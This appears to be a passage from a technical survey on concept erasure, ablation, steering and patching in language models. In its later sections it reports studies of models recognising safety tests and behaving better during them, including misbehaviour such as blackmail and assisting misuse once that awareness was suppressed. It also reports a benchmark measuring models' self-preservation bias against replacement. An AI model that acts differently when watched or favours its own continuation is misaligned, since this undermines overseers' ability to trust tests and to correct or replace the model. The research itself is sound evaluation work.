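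Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two collections of tweets. One tweet task was to predict sentiment, and the other was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The concept to erase from both collections was race, with labels inferred from dialect. On BERT representations, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about chance on all three datasets. The best earlier method left it between 8 and 14 percentage points above chance.

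The Obliviator experiments measured how much task information erasure removes most clearly on the sentiment data, by varying how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated. The representations came from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emoji, and Obliviator did not use the sentiment labels. In each setting, the percentage of sad tweets written in African American English was 100 minus the percentage of happy tweets written in it.

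| Happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | When probes predict race with 65% accuracy | When probes predict race with 55% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and by almost 15 points in the most skewed sample. Akbari and colleagues attribute this pattern to the biased estimate of HSIC that skewed samples give. But part of the loss would remain even with a perfect estimate. Suppose two dialects are equally common, and 80% of the tweets in one are happy but only 20% in the other. A sentiment prediction that is independent of dialect must label the same share of tweets happy in both. Because the true shares differ by 60 points, the error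 rates for the two dialects must add up to at least 60%, so the prediction is wrong for at least 30% of tweets overall.

### How much can survive perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a general limit on what an eraser can keep. Let r(X) be the erased representation. If r(X) is independent of Z, then

I(r(X); X) ≤ H(X | Z),

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows Z. The proof is short. Since the eraser sees only X, the information that r(X) carries about X equals the information it carries about X and Z together. This splits into the part about Z, which is zero, and the part about X given Z, which cannot exceed H(X | Z).

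For example, suppose X takes 1,024 equally likely values, half with Z = 0 and half with Z = 1. X has 10 bits of uncertainty, and knowing Z leaves 9. A perfect eraser can keep 9 of the 10 bits by pairing each of the 512 values in one class with a different value in the other and outputting only the number of the pair. Each number is equally likely in both classes, so it gives no information about Z, but together with Z it identifies X exactly.

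The analysis assumes that X, Z and r(X) each take finitely many values, that X has more possible values than Z, and that each value of X occurs with only one value of Z, so X determines the concept. If X only made some values of Z more likely, H(X | Z) would be larger and perfect erasure could keep more information. Real representations are continuous, though the paper points out that the embeddings of a fixed vocabulary form a finite set. Perfect erasure may also be unable to reach the limit when the probabilities in the two classes do not match up as well as they do here.

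An eraser that loses only one bit in ten can still remove the information a task needs, because the limit H(X | Z) counts all bits equally. For example, an eraser that gives female nurses and male surgeons the same output could keep 9 bits about X and lose the profession. A method that comes close to the limit therefore still needs a test of whether the remaining information is useful for the task.

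### Reconstruction plus independence

The pairing trick works because the pair number and the concept together determine X. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, turn this into a training objective. An encoder produces the erased representation r(x). A decoder receives r(x) together with the true concept label z and tries to reconstruct x. Training minimises

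‖x − d(r(x), z)‖² + λ · HSIC(r(X), Z),

averaged over the data, where λ sets how much weight independence gets. The decoder has the label already, so the encoder gains nothing by including it. In the sign example, an ideal encoder outputs a, and the decoder uses s to rebuild (a, a·s). X has two bits, and the encoder keeps one, which is the most that the limit allows.

Simai and colleagues proved that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together always reach H(X | Z), provided that X is a one-to-one function of the concept and another factor U that is independent of the concept. This assumption is false for the biographies, because U would include profession, which correlates with gender. They call the assumption idealised, and in a simulation they found that small violations did little harm. The theorem does not show that training will find a representation that achieves both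 perfect reconstruction and perfect independence.

They compared their method with Obliviator on the biographies at similar levels of gender leakage. They ran Obliviator both with and without profession labels, which their own method never used. The figures are approximate.

| Source of representations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
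|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Men make up 53.7% of the biographies, so the Llama probe is still about nine points better than always guessing "male". With that exception, the method brings probe accuracy close to chance, and it keeps far more profession accuracy than Obliviator does. Its advantage is smaller on the tweets, where it matches the supervised version of Obliviator at detecting mentions and does better on sentiment when leakage is low.

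Nonlinear erasure can also reduce differences in treatment more than linear erasure can. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator, applied to frozen BERT representations, cut the true-positive-rate gap between men and women from 0.157 to 0.046. Removing one direction and refitting the classifier had cut the gap by at most a quarter. However, Obliviator's profession accuracy on BERT was only about 60% in the comparison above, so the smaller gap came with many more mistakes overall.

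Erasing a concept against every possible predictor may be intractable in general, and these results do not refute that. LEACE has an exact formula, but Obliviator has to solve a nested optimisation problem with no known closed form. Even in the finite setting of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, finding the best way to match unequal classes is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, although a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum. The newer methods show only that a learned eraser can defeat the probes that researchers tried on a few benchmark datasets.

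These methods also solve a somewhat different problem from editing a running model. Obliviator produces a new list of numbers for a new classifier, and the original model's later layers could not take that list as input. The encoder of Simai and colleagues does the same, and its output can only be converted back to the model's own format by the decoder, which puts a concept value back in.

### Leakage within task groups

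Even if r(X) is fully independent of Z, someone who also knows the task label may be able to recover the concept. In the sign example, the ideal encoder outputs a, which is independent of s. If the task label is a·s, anyone who knows both a and the label can multiply them to recover s.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for hospitals that share embeddings, the representations a model computes from medical images. It distinguishes two ways to infer a sensitive attribute. Imputation uses only the task label, which is correlated with the attribute. Conditional leakage is the further information the embedding gives about the attribute among cases with the same label. No eraser can prevent imputation by someone who has the label, so the paper argues that a privacy test should focus on conditional leakage.

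For a two-valued task and concept that are correlated, they proved that linear guardedness over the whole dataset and linear guardedness within each task group cannot both hold unless the representation loses its linear signal for the task. To see why, suppose that within each task group both concept values have the same mean representation, m₁ for positive cases and m₀ for negative ones. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of positive cases among inputs with Z = 1 and Z = 0. The overall means for the two concept values then differ by

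(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

This is zero only if the task and the concept are uncorrelated (π₁ = π₀) or the task groups have the same mean (m₁ = m₀). LEACE makes the overall difference zero, so if the task and the concept are correlated and LEACE preserves any linear task signal, a difference must remain inside the groups.

Testing the whole population at once can miss that difference. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, both genders averaged 8 on a linear score, but men scored 6 points higher than women within each profession. An audit might measure how well this score identifies men using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen man scores above a randomly chosen woman, where 0.5 is chance. If everyone scores the average for their gender and profession, the AUROC is 0.36, or 0.64 with the ranking reversed. Knowing only the profession gives 0.8. Within each profession, the score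 separates men from women perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but an auditor who compared only 0.64 with 0.8 might conclude that the representation adds nothing beyond profession.

He and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. After LEACE, conditional leakage remained in all four vision models they tested on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Whole-population tests and tests within groups disagreed more when the task and attribute were more strongly correlated. On chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. An attack on the LEACE-erased embeddings did worse at detecting chest tubes than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings would pass the usual audit. Yet attackers could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same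 diagnosis.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, instead removes the differences in means within each task group. On the X-rays, linear classifiers recovered most of the task performance they had lost under LEACE, while conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. The improvement is therefore mainly in usefulness, and nonlinear attacks within a group remain possible. TC-LEACE's guarantee suits cases where recipients may know the diagnosis and the concern is what they can learn beyond it. A developer whose hiring score must have the same average for men and women needs guardedness over the whole population instead.

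### Which checks to run

A developer who reports that a concept is gone should first try several kinds of nonlinear probe. While developing Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues tested an eraser against neural-network probes with two hidden layers, which scored no better than chance. A support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel, another kind of nonlinear classifier, predicted the concept with about 80% accuracy from the same representation. After Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well, which showed that the concept had still been there and the networks had been hard to train. In their final tests, they ran three neural networks and seven settings of the support vector machine and reported the highest accuracy of the ten.

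Testing the probes themselves also helps. A probe should succeed on the unedited representation and find a signal the developer has planted, such as a sign product hidden in two coordinates. Akbari and colleagues also checked whether a network with five hidden layers could fit the concept labels in its own training data. As erasure progressed, even its training accuracy fell to near chance. This is strong evidence that the classes overlap, because a flexible network can usually memorise labels when the points are distinct. Akbari and colleagues distrust the two-dimensional scatter plots common in this field because these often distort distances and make clusters look more or less separate than they are.

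Fresh data matter even more for learned erasers than for LEACE, since a neural network can reduce the HSIC on its training examples without doing so on new ones. The developer needs separate data for fitting the eraser, training the probes and scoring them. A permutation test can supplement the probes by computing the HSIC on held-out data, then shuffling the concept labels many times and recomputing it after each shuffle. If the real value is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, the test has detected no dependence, although a test with a different kernel width might.

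The developer should then repeat the probes within each task group, giving the probe the task label as well. He and colleagues recommend checking each group's result separately, because a weighted average can hide a group in which the attack succeeds. In a small group, such as 40 male nurses in the test set, a probe that scores at chance may only mean that there were too few examples to tell.

The last check is to refit the downstream model on the erased representation, with as many classes as the real task has, and measure how well the concept can be inferred from its predicted labels. If the concern is unequal treatment, the developer should also measure the true-positive-rate gap again. Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment is a reason to refit twice, once with a classifier trained for the task and once with one trained to leak the concept. The first estimates how much a user who only wants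 to predict professions would reveal by accident, and the second estimates how much someone could extract on purpose. A developer who releases the representations to strangers should plan for the second estimate.

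## Using ablation and steering to find out what a model relies on

Researchers test a diagnostic claim by ablating or steering a feature, and the two edits give different kinds of evidence.

Suppose a model writes a street address only when two features are active together. One detects that the text is about where someone lives, and the other detects that an address would fit next, as in "she lives at". Ablating the first feature stops the addresses. Steering it upwards in the middle of a recipe doesn't produce one, because the second feature is still off. Now suppose that in another model, either of two features is enough to produce an address. Ablating one of them doesn't stop the addresses on prompts that activate both, but steering it upwards on a prompt that activates neither produces an address.

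Ablation tests whether a model needs a feature to produce a behaviour on the tested inputs, while steering tests whether the feature can cause that behaviour in the same context. Steering alone could miss a feature that the first model needs, and ablation alone could miss a feature that is sufficient by itself in the second. Ablation results also depend on the choice of prompts. On prompts that activate only one of the second model's features, ablating that feature would have stopped the model from producing the addresses.

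### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. They erased a concept from one layer using INLP, which projects out one learned direction after another. They then ran the remaining layers on the edited representation and measured how much worse the model became at its usual task. *LEACE* repeated the test on BERT with both INLP and its own method, erasing part of speech (18 categories such as noun and verb) and measuring how well the model predicted words.

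Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, which is enough because 18 class averages can differ in at most 17 independent directions.

INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE changed them only mildly up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Linear probes would have suggested earlier layers, since they detect part of speech best there.

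The INLP result is harder to interpret because INLP removed so much besides part of speech. The earlier example X = (g + s, g) shows how this can mislead. Suppose the model's output is the second number, g, so the concept s has no effect on it. LEACE turns X into (g, g) and leaves the output unchanged, whereas INLP turns X into (0, 0) and destroys it. A researcher who saw the INLP result might conclude that the model relied on s. The experiment included a control that removed random dimensions, but it removed only 18, so it is a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP, which removed 360.

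The LEACE result suggests that BERT's use of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, but BERT may instead be recovering from erasures at earlier layers. After an erasure at layer 3, the representation still contains plenty of information about the word itself, and the next layers may be able to work out its part of speech again. After an erasure near the end of the network, few layers are left to do this.

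### Scrubbing every layer

Concept scrubbing addresses this problem by erasing the concept again at every layer. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the first layer's inputs for a large sample of text.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to those inputs and their concept labels.
3. Apply the eraser to the inputs.
4. Run the layer on the erased inputs to get the inputs to the next layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining layer, then keep all the erasers in place when testing the model.

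The order matters because each erasure changes what the later layers receive. An eraser fitted to layer 10 of the untouched model may fail once layers 1 to 9 have erasers too.

The *LEACE* experiment erased part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to test the models. It measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The comparisons included random erasure, which removed the same number of randomly chosen dimensions at every layer, and SAL (spectral attribute removal), a cruder eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features.

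| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
| Token frequencies only, no model | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B with LEACE raised its loss by 1.04 bits per byte, while scrubbing with SAL raised it by 2.55. Both methods target the same linear information, so the difference comes mostly from damage to other information. A researcher who had only SAL would have overestimated the importance of part of speech by a factor of about two and a half.

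The LEACE figures aren't clean estimates either. LEACE also removes anything else that covaries with part of speech, which inflates the effect, and it leaves nonlinear traces that the model may still use, which reduces the effect. After scrubbing with LEACE, Pythia 6.9B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than a predictor that ignores context, so some of the drop in performance probably comes from damage to other features.

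Random erasure shows that the models can tolerate losing a few dimensions at every layer. But LLaMA 7B's representations have 4,096 dimensions, so removing fewer than 20 at random takes away less than half a percent of the variance on average. The directions that encode part of speech may account for much more. So although random erasure removes as many dimensions as LEACE, it may disturb the representation less. The large losses under LEACE are still good evidence that these models use linear information about part of speech, but how much they use it is uncertain.

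### Backup features and self-repair

Ablation understates a feature's role when another part of the model can produce the same effect. Sometimes this backup is already active, as in the model where either of two features could produce an address. In other cases it becomes active only after the ablation, a response researchers call self-repair.

Suppose layer 5 writes an address signal of strength a = 3, and layer 8 adds max(0, 3 − a) to the same signal. In the unedited model, layer 8 adds nothing and the total is 3. If a researcher ablates the signal at layer 5, layer 8 adds 3 and the total is still 3. The ablation therefore appears to have no effect, although layer 5 supplies the whole signal in the unedited model.

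One control is to hold layer 8 at zero, its value in the unedited run. The total then falls from 3 to 0. That drop is layer 5's contribution, which answers the diagnostic question. A developer who wants the model to stop writing addresses needs the result with layer 8 free to respond, because that backup will be running when people use the model.

Ablating several candidate features together controls for backups that are already active. The number of tests grows quickly, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. Erasing a whole concept avoids the search for pairs, and repeating the erasure at every layer also removes the concept if later layers write it back in linear form.

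### Activations that no ordinary input produces

Steering can overstate a feature's role by putting the model into a state that it would never reach on its own. For example, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied models' recognition that they are being tested. They steered four models along a direction that separates prompts mentioning a real user from prompts mentioning an AI evaluator. At strength 1, their steering vector was as long as the average activation at the steered layer. If the vector is at right angles to an activation of average length, adding it turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it about 41% longer.

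Another language model scored the outputs from 0, for no mention of being tested, to 3, for strategic adaptation to the test. Steering towards evaluation raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The effect was irregular in Qwen3-32B, and the model returned nothing at some combinations of layer and strength. Heidari and colleagues excluded these empty responses from the averages. The results show that the direction can make some models write about being tested, but not that it has this effect at the strengths ordinary prompts produce.

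A useful control is to compare the steered value of v·x with its range on real inputs. In the toy address model, where the two groups of sentences averaged 7 and 2, steering a sentence from 2 to 7 keeps its score within the normal range, but steering it to 40 does not. The researcher can also raise the steering strength in small steps to see whether the behaviour changes before the text becomes incoherent. The representation as a whole may still be abnormal when this one score is in range, but the check rules out the crudest mistakes.

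Steering can also produce a behaviour by accident if it interferes with the prompt. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered SAE features in Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, while it played characters such as a teacher or a dog. They added or subtracted twice the highest activation each feature had reached in their data. Steering four of the features made the model drop its character and talk like an assistant about how it would play the part. But the steering might have damaged the instruction to play a character, leaving the model in its default role. To check, they began steering only after the model had given a reply in character. Three of the four features still made it talk like an assistant, so damage to the first instruction could not fully explain their effect.

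### Subspace-patching illusions

Patching avoids invented values by copying activations from a real run. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, a source and a target, and replaces part of the target's representation with the corresponding part of the source's. To patch only along a direction v, the researcher computes

x′ = x_target + (v·x_source − v·x_target)v.

Every value comes from a real input, but the combination may still be unnatural. Suppose the representation on ordinary inputs is (c, 0), where c is 1 if a sentence contains an address and −1 if it doesn't. Later layers ignore c and output the second number, so on these inputs the output is 0 whether or not the sentence contains an address.

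Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 from a source at (1, 0) to a target at (−1, 0) moves the target to (0, 1) and changes the output from 0 to 1. A probe along v also predicts the concept perfectly. The model never uses this direction to represent addresses, although both results suggest that it does. The patch uses the difference in the first coordinate, which carries the concept but has no effect on the output, to switch on the second coordinate, which affects the output but is inactive on normal inputs.

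This risk is greater when a search procedure chooses the direction that changes the output most, because such a search tends to select directions like v. Two controls expose the problem in the example. The first is to patch the whole representation, which moves the target to (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. An effect is suspicious if it appears when the researcher copies one direction but vanishes when they copy everything. The second control is to patch only along the part of v that later layers can read. Here that part is (0, 1), and the source and target have the same value along it, so nothing changes.

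### Directions that are not specific to the concept

Steering may change a behaviour reliably for reasons that have little to do with the direction's label. The usual control is to steer with random vectors of the same length. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how much this control can show. They built a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, by averaging the differences between the activations in many pairs of contrasting examples. They then added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B.

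Vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They measured the change by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For small edits, the change in a behaviour score s is approximately

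Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

κ is the KL divergence, ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the matrix F measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small step in each direction. Fixing κ puts all the vectors on the same budget. Any remaining difference in effect depends on how well v lines up with the behaviour, relative to how much it disturbs everything else.

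They compared the real direction with three groups of 320 controls. The first group was random in every dimension. The second was random within the eight dimensions where activations vary most. For the third, they rebuilt the direction from the same pairs, using a coin flip to decide whether to swap the two members of each pair. The real direction raised the anti-sycophancy score by 4.23 on average.

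| Control | Effect exceeded by 5% of draws | Draws that beat the real direction | Adjusted p-value | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random within the top eight dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Swapped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the real direction beat the first two groups but not the third. With only 100 random vectors per group, no direction could have met that threshold, because the lowest possible p-value after correcting for three comparisons would be 3/101, or about 0.03.

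Fully random vectors are an easy control to beat because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the real direction. Qwen3-14B's representations have 5,120 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and any fixed one typically has a magnitude of around 1/√5120, or 0.014. Beating this control shows that the direction does more than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size, but the direction could still represent confidence or a preference for one answer format rather than sycophancy.

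The controls made from swapped pairs have the opposite weakness, because many of them resemble the real direction. If every pair differs by exactly the same vector d, the average after swapping some pairs still points along d or −d, unless all the copies of d cancel out. Rescaling the average to the same budget restores its full strength. About half of the controls are then identical to the real direction, so it can't pass this test even though its pairs are perfectly consistent.

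Luo and colleagues showed that the spread of the cosines is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real direction at length one, and rms is the root mean square. A is 1 when all the differences lie along one line. Collecting more pairs doesn't necessarily reduce A, because the number of pairs cancels out of the formula. In the sycophancy test A was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58. All four draws that beat the real direction had cosines above 0.8, so they were near copies of it. The failed comparison is therefore weak evidence against the direction, and Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines alongside the p-value. They left the verdict itself unchanged.

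The direction also failed a stricter test that looked at the questions where it worked worst. Seven of the 128 questions moved at least 1.5 points the wrong way, which was no better than the controls. This failure is hard to interpret because Luo and colleagues had not established how often the test would detect a real effect. A direction that makes a model continue English text in French passed the full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so passing is possible. However, neither pass held up in a conservative analysis that allowed for small violations of the statistical assumptions.

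Reversing the vector is another easy check. The negative of the sycophancy direction moved the score by −3.90, nearly equal and opposite to the original effect. If the vector and its negative had both moved the score the same way, general disruption would have been a more likely explanation.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

These problems matter most when someone uses a diagnostic intervention to judge whether a model is safe. Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In October 2025, Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of its safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests tempted the model to commit crimes such as blackmail, and it often wrote that it was being tested. In a passage Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic explains that it doesn't trust the results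 to represent real behaviour.

Steering may offer a way around this. Researchers find a direction that separates tests from ordinary use, steer against it during a test, and see whether the model behaves worse. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), using models they had trained to act differently in tests and in deployment, so they knew what the deployment behaviour should look like. Steering brought out that behaviour on prompts that would otherwise have triggered the test behaviour.

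Anthropic has applied the idea to its own models, where nobody knows in advance what the model relies on. One example is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for a model released in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* explains that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training and became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed such features, the model wrote much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases misbehaved more.

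Later models gave different results. With Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, Anthropic again reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but its misbehaviour hardly changed. Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios that resembled these tests, so the model may have depended less on recognising a test to behave well. That explanation is plausible, but the steering results don't establish it.

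In early 2026, Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour. The model became more likely to follow harmful operator instructions and to assist with misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two possible explanations from the report. The first is that the model would help with misuse more often in real deployment than the tests suggest. The second is that the model recognises misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and would do the same with real users. In that case, the steering disabled a safeguard that would normally be active in deployment.

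thezvi remarks that it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to apply the same vector to realistic misuse requests that the model already represents as ordinary use. If the vector only changes whether the model represents the situation as a test, it should have little effect there. If the model becomes more willing to help with those requests too, the vector is probably interfering with how it recognises misuse.

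By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but evaluation awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another Anthropic report, argues that the company underestimates evaluation awareness and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down.

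Results from open models support the second point. Heidari and colleagues trained probes that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and how clearly the model wrote about being tested was below 0.19. In four of the six models, random directions reached a higher peak correlation than the probe did. If a model mentions tests less often after steering, that is therefore poor evidence that steering has removed the underlying representation.

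### The self-preservation test

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used steering to check whether evaluation awareness was distorting their results in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. In their test, a model recommends whether a company should replace a deployed AI system with one that scores higher, answering once as the deployed system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the deployed system when answering as that system, but replacing it when answering as the replacement, even though the scores are the same both times.

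They steered two models using the method of Hua and colleagues. The last column gives the share of outputs containing phrases such as "this is a test".

| Model | Steering | Self-preservation rate | Outputs that mention being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | None | 56.7% | 0.8% |
| | Suppress awareness | 56.2% | 0.7% |
| | Increase awareness | 39.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | None | 33.2% | 1.0% |
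| | Suppress awareness | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| | Increase awareness | 27.0% | 1.3% |

In Nemotron, suppressing awareness of being tested barely changed the measured bias. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of systematic distortion. But fewer than 1% of the unsteered model's outputs mentioned being tested, so there was little visible awareness to suppress. The same result could occur if the model rarely recognised the test, or if it recognised the test without writing so and the steering vector did not affect that representation.

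Steering towards greater test awareness lowered the self-preservation rate by almost 17 points. This suggests the direction can affect the behaviour, and that a more test-aware model might look less biased than it is. However, the comparison did not include random vectors of similar strength, so part of the drop could come from general disruption. In Qwen, steering towards or away from awareness lowered the rate, which is hard to explain by awareness alone. Qwen's unsteered rate also varied by about 15 points between runs, so the changes may be noise.

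Migliarini and colleagues could not steer the models for which this question matters most. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned being tested in 9.4% of its outputs and had a self-preservation rate of only 12.7%. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which Anthropic doesn't give to outside researchers, so the team could not tell whether the rate was low because the model usually behaves this way or because it recognised the test.

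### From a steered test to deployment

A steered model in a test still differs from an unsteered model in deployment. Besides changing the model's representation of being tested, the steering vector may change its caution or its tendency to discuss its own reasoning. Deployment also differs from a test in ways that a single direction is unlikely to capture, such as long conversations and access to private files.

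Steering with random vectors helps test whether an increase in misbehaviour comes from arbitrary damage to the model. If random vectors that produce the same KL divergence on neutral prompts as the evaluation-awareness vector cause just as much misbehaviour, the model's good behaviour is easily disrupted, and the result isn't specific evidence about evaluation awareness. If the awareness vector causes much more, arbitrary damage is an unlikely explanation, but there are other possible causes, since the vector might also encode fiction or suspicion. A tester can check for these by steering with directions built from similar pairs of prompts that contrast fictional with factual text, or suspicious with trustworthy requests.

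The most direct check is to compare the steered model's behaviour in a test with the ordinary model's behaviour in real use. Hua and colleagues could do this because they had trained the difference into their models. A difference that arises by itself may be harder to steer. For a commercial model, a developer could compare common behaviours, such as flattery, with records of real conversations. Testers most want the method to work for blackmail and sabotage, but these are probably too rare in those records for a useful comparison. If steering increases these behaviours in a test, that is a reason to distrust a good result from the unsteered model, but it doesn't show how often the model will misbehave in deployment.

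## Testing whether steering controls behaviour

A developer who steers a model to make it safer needs to know how often it will still misbehave. Most published experiments measure the average change in behaviour over a set of test questions, but behaviour can improve on average while many individual answers get worse.

### Making a steering vector

The most studied recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used it for the first systematic test of how steering works from one input to the next. Each of their prompts asks a question and offers two answers, labelled (A) and (B). One answer shows the behaviour of interest and the other doesn't. The researcher runs the model on the prompt twice, filling in a different letter each time, and records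 the activations at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over n prompts:

s = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here a(x, y) is the activation at the chosen layer when prompt x ends with answer y, and the plus sign marks the answer that shows the behaviour. Both runs use the same question, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what they encode about its topic. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned the letters A and B to the two answers, because otherwise the vector might mostly encode the choice of one letter over the other.

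At run time, the researcher adds λs to the activations. Setting λ = 1 moves the average activation for the unwanted answer onto the average for the wanted one.

To choose the layer, Tan and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset and tried every layer on it. Layer 13 worked best for most behaviours in Llama-2-7b-Chat, and layer 21 did in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They varied λ between −1.5 and 1.5. A small λ may have no visible effect and a large one can turn the text into nonsense, so using a vector requires searching for a value in between. The final test needs inputs that weren't used to choose the layer or λ.

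### A positive average with three inputs going the wrong way

Suppose a developer steers a model towards honesty and tests it on ten questions. The score for each question is the model's logit (its raw output before the softmax) for the honest answer minus its logit for the dishonest one. The model gives the honest answer when the score is above zero.

| Question | Score before steering | Shift | Score after steering |
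|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +4 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| 6 | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 9 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| 10 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The average shift is +1.2, and the number of honest answers rises from five to seven, so a paper could fairly report that steering increased honesty. But the shift is negative on three of the ten questions, including question 10, where steering turned an honest answer into a dishonest one.

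The share of inputs that move the wrong way differs from the failure rate. Question 8 still gets an honest answer despite moving the wrong way, and question 5 moved the right way but still gets a dishonest answer. A claim that steering controls behaviour depends on the last column, where three answers are dishonest. The shifts matter because they show whether the vector has the effect its label describes. A vector that moves 30% of inputs the wrong way is unlikely to become safe at a higher strength.

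### How often steering backfires

Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 behaviours, including sycophancy, political and religious views, and willingness to let people change the model's goals. For every behaviour, the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, and on some inputs it was the opposite of what was intended. For several behaviours, this happened on almost half of the inputs. They repeated the search for the best layer on the behaviours that responded worst and found nearly the same layers, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures.

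Part of the variation came from the question format. Some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was labelled (B), others when it was labelled (A), and many when it was "Yes". Balancing the training data between these options did not remove the problem. A developer who tested only questions with "Yes" as the safe answer could get a much better result than the vector would give in real use.

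Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 of these datasets. They made each vector from 250 training pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering worked on average, but it had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, such as adding instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly better than the others.

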